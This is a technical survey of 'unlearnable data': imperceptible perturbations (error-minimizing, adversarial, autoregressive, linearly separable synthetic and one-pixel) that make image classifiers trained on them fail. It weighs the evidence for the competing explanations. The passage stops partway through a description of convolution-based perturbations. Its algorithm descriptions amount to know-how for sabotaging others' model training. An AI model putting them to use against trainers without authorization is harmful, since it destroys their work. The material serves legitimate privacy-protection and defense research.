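# Why some small perturbations make data unlearnable, and how well the explanations hold up

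## What unlearnable data is and what has to be explained

Unlearnable data is training data that someone has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a neural network trained on it does badly on ordinary, unchanged data. The labels stay correct, so a picture of a ship is still labeled "ship". Nearly all of the research concerns photographs. People who post pictures online have little control over who collects them to train a model, and the usual aim is to protect them by making the collected copies useless for training. Researchers also call these changes availability attacks or availability poisons, because they sabotage the work of whoever trains the network.

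Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as bird, ship and truck, and ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers. After normal training, ResNet-18 classifies about 94% of unseen test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 after adding a small change, or perturbation, to every training image. No pixel value moved by more than 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, a limit called the perturbation budget and usually written 8/255. The network reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed images but only 6.25% on the test photographs, which is worse than guessing. It did no better on the original versions of the photographs it had trained on (6.16%).

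Other ways of computing the perturbations give similar but less extreme results. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared eight earlier methods in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* and found clean test accuracy, meaning accuracy on unperturbed test images, of between 11% and 24%. Random noise in place of the computed perturbations gave 94.11%, compared with 94.45% for clean data. The damage therefore comes from something about the pattern of the perturbations, not merely their presence, and researchers disagree about which feature of the pattern is responsible.

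### The objective

The data owner perturbs the images before releasing them and cannot change them afterwards. Someone else then trains a network on them, using an architecture and training procedure the owner doesn't know. The owner adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each training image $x_i$, which has label $y_i$. The perturbation is class-wise if every image in a class gets the same $\delta$, and sample-wise if each image gets its own.

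Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For classification, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to 0 for a confident right answer and about 2.3 for an even guess among ten classes. The gradient is the list of slopes that measure how the loss would change if each of the network's weights rose a little. Training moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, many thousands of times. Several of the methods below depend on doing the same calculation for pixels instead of weights, which gives the direction in which to change an image to raise or lower the loss.

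With $f$ for the network, $\theta$ for its weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the owner's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8/255.$$

The second line is ordinary training, which finds the weights that minimize the loss on the perturbed images. The first line is the search for perturbations that make those weights perform as badly as possible on clean test images. Nobody can solve this directly for a deep network because, as Fowl and colleagues point out, a single step of improving $\delta$ would require running all of training and then backpropagating through it.

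Every practical method therefore replaces the two-level problem with something easier. Most of these methods optimise a quantity other than the outcome they achieve, so their success does not follow from their objective, which is a large part of why it needs explaining.

*SoK*, a review of the field by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), calls for test performance to stay below a low threshold with high probability, a stricter standard than one network's failure. The data's owner wants this to hold for every learning algorithm someone else might use. Experiments can test only a few networks and training methods, so they support unlearnability for those but don't establish it for others.

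### Shortcuts

In a classification network, every layer except the last forms the feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features. Test accuracy can be low because the feature extractor learned no useful features or because the last layer puts its weight on the wrong ones, and the accuracy figure alone does not distinguish the two cases.

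Most explanations rely on the idea of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is meant for. In the standard example, nearly all the cows in a training set stand in meadows, so a network can learn to label them correctly from the green background and then fail on a cow without one. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that a network would learn the background because a large green area is easier to learn than the shape of an animal and is enough to label the training images correctly.

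A perturbation could be a deliberate shortcut that accompanies the label in every training image and is absent from every test image. But a natural shortcut such as grass is plainly visible, while a perturbation is very faint and lies on top of an object that is still intact. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this difference in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They knew of no direct evidence that deep networks would take this kind of shortcut, and set out to provide some.

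### How researchers make the perturbations

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced error-minimizing noise (EM). The data's owner trains a surrogate model, a network used only to compute the perturbations. They alternate between training the surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the perturbations for a few steps to lower its loss further, until the surrogate makes hardly any errors. A fresh ResNet-18 trained on the sample-wise version reached 19.93% test accuracy, down from 94.77% with unperturbed data.

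Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), the method of Fowl and colleagues, uses a fixed surrogate model that has already been trained on clean data. It changes each image in up to 250 small steps until the surrogate misclassifies it. One variant raises the surrogate's loss on the true label. The targeted variant lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label, which is the same for every image in a class. For example, it might move all dog images towards "cat".

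The neural tangent generalization attack (NTGA) stays closer to the two-level objective. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks change during training, to approximate what training on the perturbed images would produce. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that NTGA was the first well-known method of its kind to work without knowledge of the network under attack, and that several newer methods now outperform it.

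Autoregressive perturbations (AR) need no surrogate. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, begin with a border of random numbers and fill in the rest of the pattern from left to right and top to bottom. Each new value is a weighted sum of the eight others in a 3-by-3 window:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

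The random border makes every image's pattern different, but all images of a class share the same weights $\beta$ (one set for each colour channel). ResNet-18 ended at 11.75% accuracy.

Yu and colleagues introduced linearly separable synthetic perturbations (LSP), which they make by drawing random points that cluster by class and turning them into faint patches of colour. The method uses no neural network, and it generates perturbations for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, in seconds, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours.

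The one-pixel shortcut (OPS) of Wu and colleagues changes the fewest pixels, just one per image. For each class, they search all combinations of pixel position and eight extreme colours (8,192 on CIFAR-10) for the one that differs most, and most consistently, from that class's existing images. They then set the pixel at that position to that colour in every image of the class. Training on the altered images reduced accuracy from 94.01% to 15.56%.

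Comparisons between these methods need some care because their perturbation budgets differ. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) lists the budgets. EM, TAP and NTGA change each pixel value by at most 8/255, AR and LSP limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and OPS changes one pixel by any amount. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a length of about 1.74, while AR may use 1 and LSP about 1.3. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a length of 1.73, so by this measure an OPS perturbation can be about as large as one that uses the full 8/255 everywhere, even though it changes only one pixel.

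### The facts to account for

Any explanation of unlearnable data has to cover at least these findings:

- Random noise drawn separately for each image is nearly harmless, while one fixed random pattern per class can be ruinous.
- Perturbations that lower a surrogate's loss work, and so do perturbations that raise it.
- If part of the training set stays clean, most of the accuracy survives.
- Shallow, pretrained and adversarially trained networks resist many of the methods.

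A fixed pattern per class does not reliably make data unlearnable. Huang and colleagues found that the damage began only after about the fifteenth pass through the data, so stopping training early could avoid it. In the 2022 experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, class-wise random noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.45%, but the same noise left two other convolutional networks, VGG-19 and EfficientNet, at 81.98% and 86.89%. At half the perturbation budget, ResNet-18 reached 93.76%. A pattern perfectly correlated with the label is therefore not sufficient, and an explanation must also account for the strength of the pattern and the choice of network.

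Huang and colleagues also tried noise that raises the loss and reported that, applied image by image, it did not stop the network from learning. A few months later, Fowl and colleagues got their most damaging results from this type of noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes the difference to the number of optimisation steps per image, which was 20 in the earlier work and 250 in the later. That probably explains most of the difference, although Fowl and colleagues also applied random image transformations while computing their noise. The surrogate's loss on TAP images is high, so unlearnability cannot be explained entirely by low loss leaving the network nothing to learn.

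When Huang and colleagues perturbed four fifths of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean, ResNet-18 reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly above the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean fifth alone. Accuracy fell to about 20% only when they perturbed all the data.

Resistance also varies with the kind of network. Zhu and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 still got over 30% of test images right, while deep networks trained on such data can fall to 10%. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that the protection fails against pretrained networks, which have already learned from other images, if their early layers stay frozen during further training. Adversarial training alters the training images at each step to raise the loss, so the network stops relying on small pixel changes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it restored accuracy on EM data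 to 83.02%, about what it gives on clean data, but left accuracy on OPS data at 11.08%. *Robust error-minimizing noise* (REM), introduced in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), is a version of EM designed to withstand adversarial training by minimising the loss under it.

### The rival accounts

Yu and colleagues argue that perturbations work as shortcuts because they are linearly separable, meaning a classifier that only takes weighted sums of pixel values can sort them into the right classes. In a related account, the network reduces its loss fastest during training by using the perturbation, and once the loss is low, the gradient is too weak for the network to learn much about the image. Fowl and colleagues explain their own method differently. They say the noise contains real features of the wrong class, so the network learns to label cat features "dog".

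Zhu and colleagues argue that effective perturbations reduce the mutual information between the features of perturbed images and those of clean ones. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Liu and colleagues propose that perturbations make deep networks behave more like linear models, which may limit what they can represent. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) examines the loss landscape, which is how the loss varies with the model's weights.

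These accounts address different questions. Linear separability is a property of the perturbations that can be checked before any network trains on them. The gradient account concerns what happens during training. Linear behaviour and mutual information between features describe the trained network, and could as easily be effects of the failure as its cause. Several of the accounts could be true together, but they conflict over which property is necessary. For instance, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed in 2023 that AR perturbations are less linearly separable than clean images, yet these perturbations still make data unlearnable.

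Most of the evidence comes from small image-classification datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house-number set SVHN, and a hundred-class portion of ImageNet. Results do not always carry over to larger datasets. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues found that the untargeted version of their noise worked slightly better than the targeted version against a ResNet-18. On the full thousand-class ImageNet, the targeted version reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted version reduced it only to 36.63%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed many kinds of protective perturbations, including unlearnable data, in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* and judged evidence from beyond controlled benchmarks to be scarce.

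## Measuring the perturbations: are they linearly separable?

Linear separability is the easiest of the proposed explanations to check, because the check needs no deep network. Anyone who has both the clean and the perturbed images can subtract one from the other, which leaves the perturbation $\delta_i$, and give it the label of the image it came from. They then fit a linear classifier to these labeled perturbations. In CIFAR-10, each perturbation is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). The classifier has weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and picks the class with the highest score

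$$s_k(\delta)=w_k\cdot\delta+b_k.$$

The result is the training accuracy, the share of those same 50,000 perturbations that the classifier sorts correctly. A perfect score means that the classes differ, because this classifier has only about 30,000 weights, too few to sort 50,000 unrelated patterns with arbitrary labels. A model with enough weights could get a perfect score by memorising the labels.

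Small differences in training accuracy between papers mean little, because accuracy also depends on how the classifier is trained and for how long. For example, four papers fitted linear classifiers to the clean CIFAR-10 images and got training accuracies between 46.53% and 53.94%.

### Most perturbations separate almost perfectly

Yu and colleagues measured EM, NTGA, both versions of TAP, and DeepConfuse, an earlier method that trains a second network to generate the perturbations. The linear classifier reached 100% on all of them except untargeted TAP, where it reached 91.5%, compared with 49.9% on clean images. A small network with one hidden layer of 30 units reached 99.9% on untargeted TAP but only 70.1% on clean images.

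Surrogate models are usually built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a piecewise linear function. This alone might make the perturbations linearly separable. To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with Tanh units, which respond along a smooth curve, and computed EM and TAP perturbations again. The linear classifier still reached 100% on EM and targeted TAP, and 92.7% on untargeted TAP.

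Perfect separation is expected for class-wise perturbations, because there are only ten different patterns $v_1,\dots,v_{10}$, and a linear classifier with $w_k=v_k$ and $b_k=-\tfrac12\|v_k\|^2$ always picks the nearest one. It is more puzzling for sample-wise perturbations, since every image has its own pattern.

In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) measured how alike the patterns within a class are using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average within a class was 0.78 for NTGA, 0.12 for EM, 0.025 for TAP-style error-maximizing noise and 0.001 for AR.

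Most of these values look low, but in 3,072 dimensions even a small shared component can be much larger than chance would produce. If patterns of length 1 have an average similarity of 0.025, their average component along the direction of their class mean is $\sqrt{0.025}\approx0.16$. A random pattern of length 1 typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.018$ along any given direction. The shared component is therefore about nine times the random level, assuming the rest of the pattern spreads evenly over all directions, which is only roughly true of real perturbations. For AR, the same calculation gives about twice the random level.

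### The autoregressive counterexample

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2023 with more methods and fitted the classifier for 500 steps instead of 50. Every method except AR, including REM, LSP and OPS, scored above 99.9%. AR scored 39.58%, well below the 53.88% for clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the AR data reached only 13.77% test accuracy. Perturbations can therefore make data unlearnable without being linearly separable. Zhu and colleagues later got a similar score for AR perturbations (42.09%), so the result doesn't depend on one fitting procedure.

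AR patterns score low because a linear classifier adds up pixel values at fixed positions, so it can separate classes only if their typical values differ at some positions. AR classes differ instead in how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. If the random numbers at the border are as often negative as positive, a pattern and its exact negative are equally likely within a class, so the class average is close to zero.

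A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, has no such difficulty. Take a filter with 1 at the current pixel and $-\beta_1,\dots,-\beta_8$ at the eight others in the window. Wherever the rule of the matching class generated the pixel, this filter outputs

$$x_t-\beta_1x_{t-1}-\dots-\beta_8x_{t-8}=0,$$

and on the patterns of other classes it generally outputs something else. A second layer then only has to find the filter whose output stays at zero. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues accordingly note that a two-layer convolutional network can separate AR perturbations, and suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

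This preserves the general idea but could make it untestable. A large enough network can separate almost any set of patterns, so someone could call every successful perturbation simple after the fact. To test the idea, "simple" has to be defined by a fixed type of classifier, chosen before anyone knows which perturbations work.

Zhu, Yu and Gao come close to defining "simple" in their test for detecting unlearnable data. They train a two-layer, fully connected network on the perturbed images themselves and flag the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The network reaches 57.33% on clean CIFAR-10 and 96.75% on AR data. They rule out three-layer networks because these fit clean images too well for the comparison to be useful. By this test, perturbed data is "simple" if the two-layer network can fit it but can't fit the clean data. Anyone can check this without knowing whether the perturbations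 make the data unlearnable.

By this standard, 17 of the 18 kinds of perturbed data tested were simple. The exception was contrastive poisoning (56.87%), but its designers aimed it at networks that learn without labels, so it may not be a fair counterexample. If someone made CIFAR-10 unlearnable with perturbations that this network could not fit, simplicity in this sense would not be necessary for unlearnability either. Researchers moved to two layers after the linear version had failed on AR, so AR is not independent evidence for the new definition.

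### When separability is guaranteed

Two papers prove that separability arises under certain conditions. The theorem of Zhu, Yu and Gao concerns whole perturbed images, not the perturbations alone. It covers $N$ images in $C$ classes, each with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Every class $k$ gets one random pattern $v_k$, whose entries are $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability. The perturbed dataset is then linearly separable with probability at least

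$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the score for class $k$ is

$$v_k\cdot(x+v_y)=v_k\cdot x+v_k\cdot v_y.$$

For the correct class, the last term is exactly $d\epsilon^2$. For a wrong class, it is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of order $\sqrt d\,\epsilon^2$. The image's own contribution, $v_k\cdot x$, also has random signs and is at most of order $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$. The correct class's term grows in proportion to $d$ and the others only in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so with enough pixels the correct class has the highest score for every image.

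CIFAR-10 images are much too small for the guarantee to apply. With $d=3072$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, the bound is far below zero. For it to be positive on a ten-class set of 50,000 images, each image would need about 250,000 values, the size of a colour photograph about 290 pixels square. Yet when Zhu, Yu and Gao tried the classifier from the proof on CIFAR-10, it labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed images correctly. The mechanism in the proof seems right, but the proof greatly overstates how many pixels it needs.

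A second version of the proof covers patterns made of $k$ uniform blocks. It replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula, so larger photographs do not improve the guarantee. In practice, patterns with only four blocks still made the perturbed images 97.15% separable.

The other theorem is about adversarial noise, the kind TAP uses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, analyse a two-layer network with one output,

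$$f(x)=a^\top\sigma(Wx),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function and the weights $W$ and $a$ are random. There are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The noise $r_i$ for image $x_i$ is a single step in the direction that raises the loss:

$$r_i=-c_i\,y_i\,\nabla f(x_i),\qquad c_i>0.$$

The label enters this formula only as a sign. If the gradients $\nabla f(x_i)$ all point in broadly the same direction, the noise for the two classes will point in opposite directions, and a linear classifier can separate them.

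The gradients do point in broadly the same direction. Each one equals $W^\top D_i a$, where $D_i$ keeps only the hidden units active for image $i$. About half the units are active for any image, so each gradient overlaps substantially with $W^\top a$, the gradient with all units active. In a simplified calculation, the overlap averages $\tfrac12$, and its variance shrinks towards zero as the image size and the network's width grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the overlap is positive for every image in the dataset. They extend the result to very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training.

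TAP meets few of these conditions. Its surrogate is a fully trained ResNet-18, there are ten classes, computing the noise takes up to 250 steps, and the budget limits each pixel value separately. The theorem assumes a limit on the noise's Euclidean length, and Zhang and colleagues say their technique doesn't extend easily to a per-pixel limit.

They also ran experiments outside the theorem's setting, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computing one-step noise from it every ten passes through the data. With a learning rate of 0.001, which keeps the weights near their starting values, a linear classifier fitted the noise perfectly throughout. It also did well on noise computed for test images, so it had not just memorised the training noise. With the usual rate of 0.1, the noise became less separable, although a two-layer network could still fit it perfectly. The number of steps used to compute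 the noise (5, 10 or 100) made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the error signal at the network's output. For the usual loss, this signal is $p-e_y$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. An untrained network's predictions contain almost no information, so the signal mostly reflects the label. A trained network's predictions are nearly correct, so the remaining signal depends on how the network spreads probability over the wrong classes for each image. Evening out the predicted probabilities while computing the noise made the noise more separable again, which supports this explanation.

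The same reasoning probably explains why untargeted TAP scores 91.5% and targeted TAP scores 100%. Targeted noise lowers the loss on a chosen wrong class $t$, so its initial error signal is $p-e_t\approx e_y-e_t$, which is nearly the same for every image in a class.

### The disagreement over TAP

In 2026, Zhu and colleagues listed TAP and AR as methods with poor linear separability, close to that of clean data. This appears to contradict the earlier figures of 91.5% and 100%. Separating the scores for perturbations alone from those for whole perturbed images resolves much of the conflict. All figures below are training accuracies of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, in percent.

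| Study | Classifier fitted to | Clean images | EM | TAP | NTGA | REM | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | perturbations | 49.9 | 100 | 91.5 untargeted, 100 targeted | 100 | – | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | perturbations | 53.88 | 100 | 100 targeted | 100 | 100 | 39.58 |
| Zhu and colleagues | perturbations | 47.99 | 99.32 | 86.53 | 99.94 | 92.97 | 42.09 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | whole images | 53.94 | 100 | 62.40 | 31.48 | 77.21 | 53.97 |
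| Zhu, Yu and Gao | whole images | 46.53 | 99.99 | 82.48 | 97.39 | 78.49 | 46.96 |
| Zhu and colleagues | whole images | 47.99 | 99.37 | 56.96 | 95.02 | 81.46 | 48.13 |

"Close to clean data" describes TAP's whole images (56.96%, against 47.99% for clean data) but not its perturbations (86.53%). Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found the same split, with 100% for the perturbations and 62.40% for the whole images. The gap between 86.53% and the earlier scores could come from the fitting procedure or the version of TAP. Zhu and colleagues do not specify the version alongside their measurements, but their figure is closer to the one for untargeted noise. AR is the only method in the table that separates poorly on both measures.

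Zhu, Yu and Gao point out that REM data never becomes linearly separable, and conclude that separability is not necessary for unlearnability. Their conclusion holds for whole images, but REM's perturbations alone score 93% to 100% on linear separability. REM is therefore not a counterexample to the original claim of Yu and colleagues, which was about the perturbations.

Whole images are harder to separate because the classifier has to respond to a faint pattern while ignoring much larger differences between photographs. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained linear classifiers on TAP, AR and REM images, the learned weights looked much like those learned from clean images. They suspect that these perturbations vary too much from image to image for a linear classifier to detect them in the whole image.

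Two discrepancies remain in the whole-image scores. The TAP figure from Zhu, Yu and Gao is at least 20 points higher than the other two, perhaps because they computed the noise differently. For NTGA, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 31.48%, while the other papers report over 95%. The low figure is probably an artefact. NTGA patterns are very similar within each class, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy on NTGA data by removing the directions that a linear classifier had learned from the whole images, which should not work if the classifier had failed to find the perturbations. They also mention a problem with the order of the images in the public NTGA files, which might be the cause.

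### What the scores leave open

Measuring the separability of the perturbations alone ignores their size. Shrinking every $\delta_i$ to a tenth leaves the perturbations exactly as separable as before, but they may no longer affect a network's training. Class-wise random noise is perfectly separable at any strength, yet in the 2022 experiments on AR, ResNet-18 still reached almost normal accuracy when the noise had half the usual budget. Separability scores for whole images do reflect perturbation size. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that EM images were 76.63% separable with a budget of 1/255, 93.15% with 2/255 and 99.87% with 4/255.

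A linear classifier's score on whole images still does not determine a network's test accuracy. In the experiments of Zhu, Yu and Gao, class-wise random noise and sample-wise EM both made CIFAR-10 almost perfectly linearly separable, with scores of 100% and 99.99%. The convolutional network DenseNet-121 reached 80.63% test accuracy when trained on the random-noise data, but only 10.05% when trained on the EM data.

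Higher separability scores also do not go with greater damage among methods that work. Zhu and colleagues ranked nine effective methods by separability and by lost accuracy. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings, was 0.03 for the perturbations and 0.28 for the whole images. This is weak evidence, because there are only nine methods and most of the separability scores are near 100%, but it suggests that the score is not useful for choosing between effective methods.

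Another difficulty is that the usual measurement uses unaltered perturbations, while standard training crops and mirrors each image at random, which moves the perturbation around. According to Zhu, Yu and Gao, these changes easily destroy linear separability, so a linear classifier trained on the altered copies no longer detects the perturbed data. Yet ResNet-18 trained on such copies of EM data still fails on clean images. It must be using something that survives the cropping and mirroring, which the usual measurement does not identify.

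For TAP, the score also doesn't distinguish between two of the rival explanations. Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise on every dog image contains cat features. If so, those features accompany the label "dog" throughout the training set, which may be enough for a linear classifier to sort the noise by label. A score of 100% could therefore be expected whether the noise is a meaningless marker for "dog" or contains cat features. Only the second explanation predicts that a network trained on this data would tend to label a clean photograph of a cat "dog".

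## Building simple perturbations to test whether separability is enough

Perturbations with a high separability score may make data unlearnable for some other reason. Researchers test this by building perturbations from scratch that are linearly separable but otherwise as simple as possible. If separability is enough to make data unlearnable, these perturbations should lower test accuracy as much as EM or TAP do. High test accuracy would mean that separability is not enough.

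Yu and colleagues designed LSP to test whether separability is sufficient to make data unlearnable. They recognised that the near-perfect scores of existing methods might reflect only a necessary condition.

### How LSP works

The algorithm needs only the labels, the image size and a patch size, which is 8 pixels here. For one colour channel of CIFAR-10, it goes as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of patches. Four patches fit across 32 pixels, and the algorithm adds a spare one in each direction, which makes 25 in all. Each pattern therefore starts as a list of 25 numbers.
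2. Give each class $y$ its own corner $c_y$ of a 25-dimensional hypercube, the equivalent of a cube with 25 directions instead of three.
3. For each image, draw 25 normally distributed random numbers $z_i$, mix them with a random matrix $A_y$ that belongs to the class, and add the corner: $v_i=z_iA_y+c_y$. The result is a cloud of points around each corner, with a different shape for each class.
4. Repeat each number to fill an 8-by-8 patch, put the patches together and crop the result to 32 by 32 pixels.
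5. Scale each pattern to a Euclidean length of about 1.3 and add it to an image with the same label. This corresponds to a typical change of 6/255 per pixel value, but individual values can exceed 8/255.

If the corners are far enough apart, a flat boundary can separate any two clouds, so the patterns are linearly separable even though every image has its own pattern.

ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% test accuracy, compared with 94.69% on clean data. In the same comparison, accuracy was 19.93% with EM and 33.29% with NTGA, and only TAP reduced it more than this noise did. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds on one processor core, while EM and TAP each needed about an hour on a graphics card for CIFAR-10 alone. Later tests found a somewhat weaker effect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues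 measured 25.75% accuracy in 2023, and Liu and colleagues, who scaled the patterns to a length of 1, measured 23.92%.

The algorithm never uses the photographs, so its patterns cannot contain cat features designed to mislead a network about dogs. It also doesn't optimise the patterns to lower or raise a surrogate network's loss. Unlearnability therefore requires neither features of the wrong class nor optimisation against a network. The result also shows that a network will rely on a shortcut this faint even when the object in the picture is still intact.

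### The same noise without patches

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is enough, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. They left out the patches and drew a separate number for every pixel, keeping the other settings the same. The points still clustered around corners of a hypercube, so the classes should still have been linearly separable, although they did not report a score for this version. But ResNet-18's test accuracy stayed high on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

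They had shown with the patched version that some separable perturbations work, but separability is sufficient only if all of them do.

They suggest that the patches help the noise withstand data augmentation, the random changes made to training images to improve accuracy. The augmentation here was cropping and mirroring. Cropping typically shifts a CIFAR-10 image by up to four pixels in each direction. An 8-by-8 patch shifted that far still covers at least a quarter of its original area. If the noise is drawn pixel by pixel, however, a shift of even one pixel puts an unrelated value at each position, so the class would no longer have a typical value there. If this is right, the signal has to be separable after the training pipeline has altered it.

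The experiment alone doesn't establish this, because Yu and colleagues did not repeat it without augmentation. Leaving out the patches also raised the number of coordinates per channel from 25 to 1,024. Each coordinate of $z_iA_y$ is a sum of as many random terms as there are coordinates, so its typical size grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1024/25}=6.4$. The coordinates of the corner $c_y$ do not grow if the hypercube keeps its side length.

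Once the patterns are scaled to a fixed length, the part shared within a class is therefore about six times weaker relative to the part that varies between images. A linear classifier can compensate by combining evidence from all 1,024 coordinates, but a convolutional network may have more trouble finding the weaker signal. The failure could come from the augmentation, the weaker shared part or both.

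### Random noise by class and by image

Class-wise random noise is an even simpler construction. For each class, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues drew one of two values at random for every pixel, scaled the pattern to the 8/255 budget and added it to all images of that class. ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 10.03%, the level of guessing. A coarser version, with four blocks of 16 by 16 pixels per class, gave 10.32%.

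The pixel-by-pixel pattern works without any correlation between neighbouring pixels, so patches are not always necessary. It probably also worked despite cropping and mirroring. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues seem to have used such augmentation, since they report 94.37% accuracy for clean data, while ResNet-18 reached only 83.93% without augmentation in tests by Liu and colleagues.

A likely reason is that all 5,000 images of a class carry the same pattern. Cropping can put it in 81 positions and mirroring doubles the number of versions to 162, but a convolutional network can recognise a small piece of a pattern wherever it appears. In LSP without patches, random variation between images obscures what the images of a class have in common.

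Random noise is nearly harmless if every image gets its own. The best evidence is an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who drew values independently between −8/255 and 8/255, either afresh for each image or once for each class. Only the class-wise noise eventually stopped ResNet-18 from learning. The 94.11% that Zhu and colleagues measured for random noise is consistent with this if they also drew the noise separately for each image.

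The pixel values have the same distribution in both forms, so the link between noise and label is what matters. The comparison cannot show that this link has to be linear, because drawing noise separately for each image removes all information about the class, linear or not.

Huang and colleagues also tested random, error-maximizing and error-minimizing class-wise patterns, all of which are perfectly separable. With error-maximizing patterns, test accuracy rose to 50% before falling, and with random patterns it peaked even higher. With error-minimizing patterns, it stayed below 23% throughout training. Some property other than separability must therefore determine how soon a network comes to rely on the pattern.

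### One pixel, and what augmentation removes

To choose the OPS pixel for class $k$, Wu and colleagues give each combination of position and target colour a score:

$$G_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}_k[D]}{\mathrm{Var}_k[D]}.$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the target colour and the pixel's original colour, summed over the three channels. The mean and variance are taken over all images in the class, so a high score requires a large and consistent change. The search takes about 30 seconds, compared with half an hour for EM.

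This one pixel affects very different networks. Test accuracy was 11.45% for DenseNet-121, 18.21% for a small vision transformer and 22.19% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. Accuracy also showed no clear trend with network size. Six versions of the same architecture, with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights, scored between 14.74% and 21.75%.

Wu and colleagues also used OPS to test more directly whether the signal has to survive training, by changing the augmentation while keeping the perturbed dataset the same. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, raised accuracy on OPS data from 15.56% to 61.68%. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, raised it to 71.18%, and the two together raised it to 79.70%. EM and LSP perturbations both cover the whole image. Cutout raised accuracy on EM data only from 19.58% to 25.83%, and Yu and colleagues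 measured 10.6% on LSP data under Cutout.

Altering more pixels makes OPS harder to remove:

| Altered pixels per image | Usual cropping and mirroring | With Cutout | With RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.56% | 61.68% | 71.18% |
| 2 | 15.24% | 39.99% | 46.45% |
| 3 | 9.74% | 25.42% | 34.66% |
| 4 | 9.71% | 20.15% | 33.51% |

The stored OPS perturbations are equally separable in every column, so separability cannot explain why the results differ between columns. The amount of signal left after augmentation can explain it. When Cutout hides the only altered pixel, the network receives an effectively clean image with a missing square, and has to use the rest of the picture to predict the label.

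### Signals in the relations between pixels

AR patterns, which make data unlearnable without being linearly separable, withstand ordinary augmentation well. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 16.89% accuracy on AR data without augmentation and 17.57% with cropping and mirroring. The same augmentation raised accuracy on LSP data from 16.06% to 23.92%. The difference makes sense because shifting an AR pattern moves the pixels together and preserves the class's rule for computing each pixel from its neighbours. Mirroring reverses the rule's direction, so the network has only one more version to learn per class.

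Convolution-based unlearnable data (CUDA) also puts the class information into relations between neighbouring pixels, but does so by blurring the photograph. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, describe the method and recreate its datasets. Each class gets a random blur filter $k_y$, which for CIFAR-10 is a 3-by-3 grid of weights. The filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its eight neighbours:

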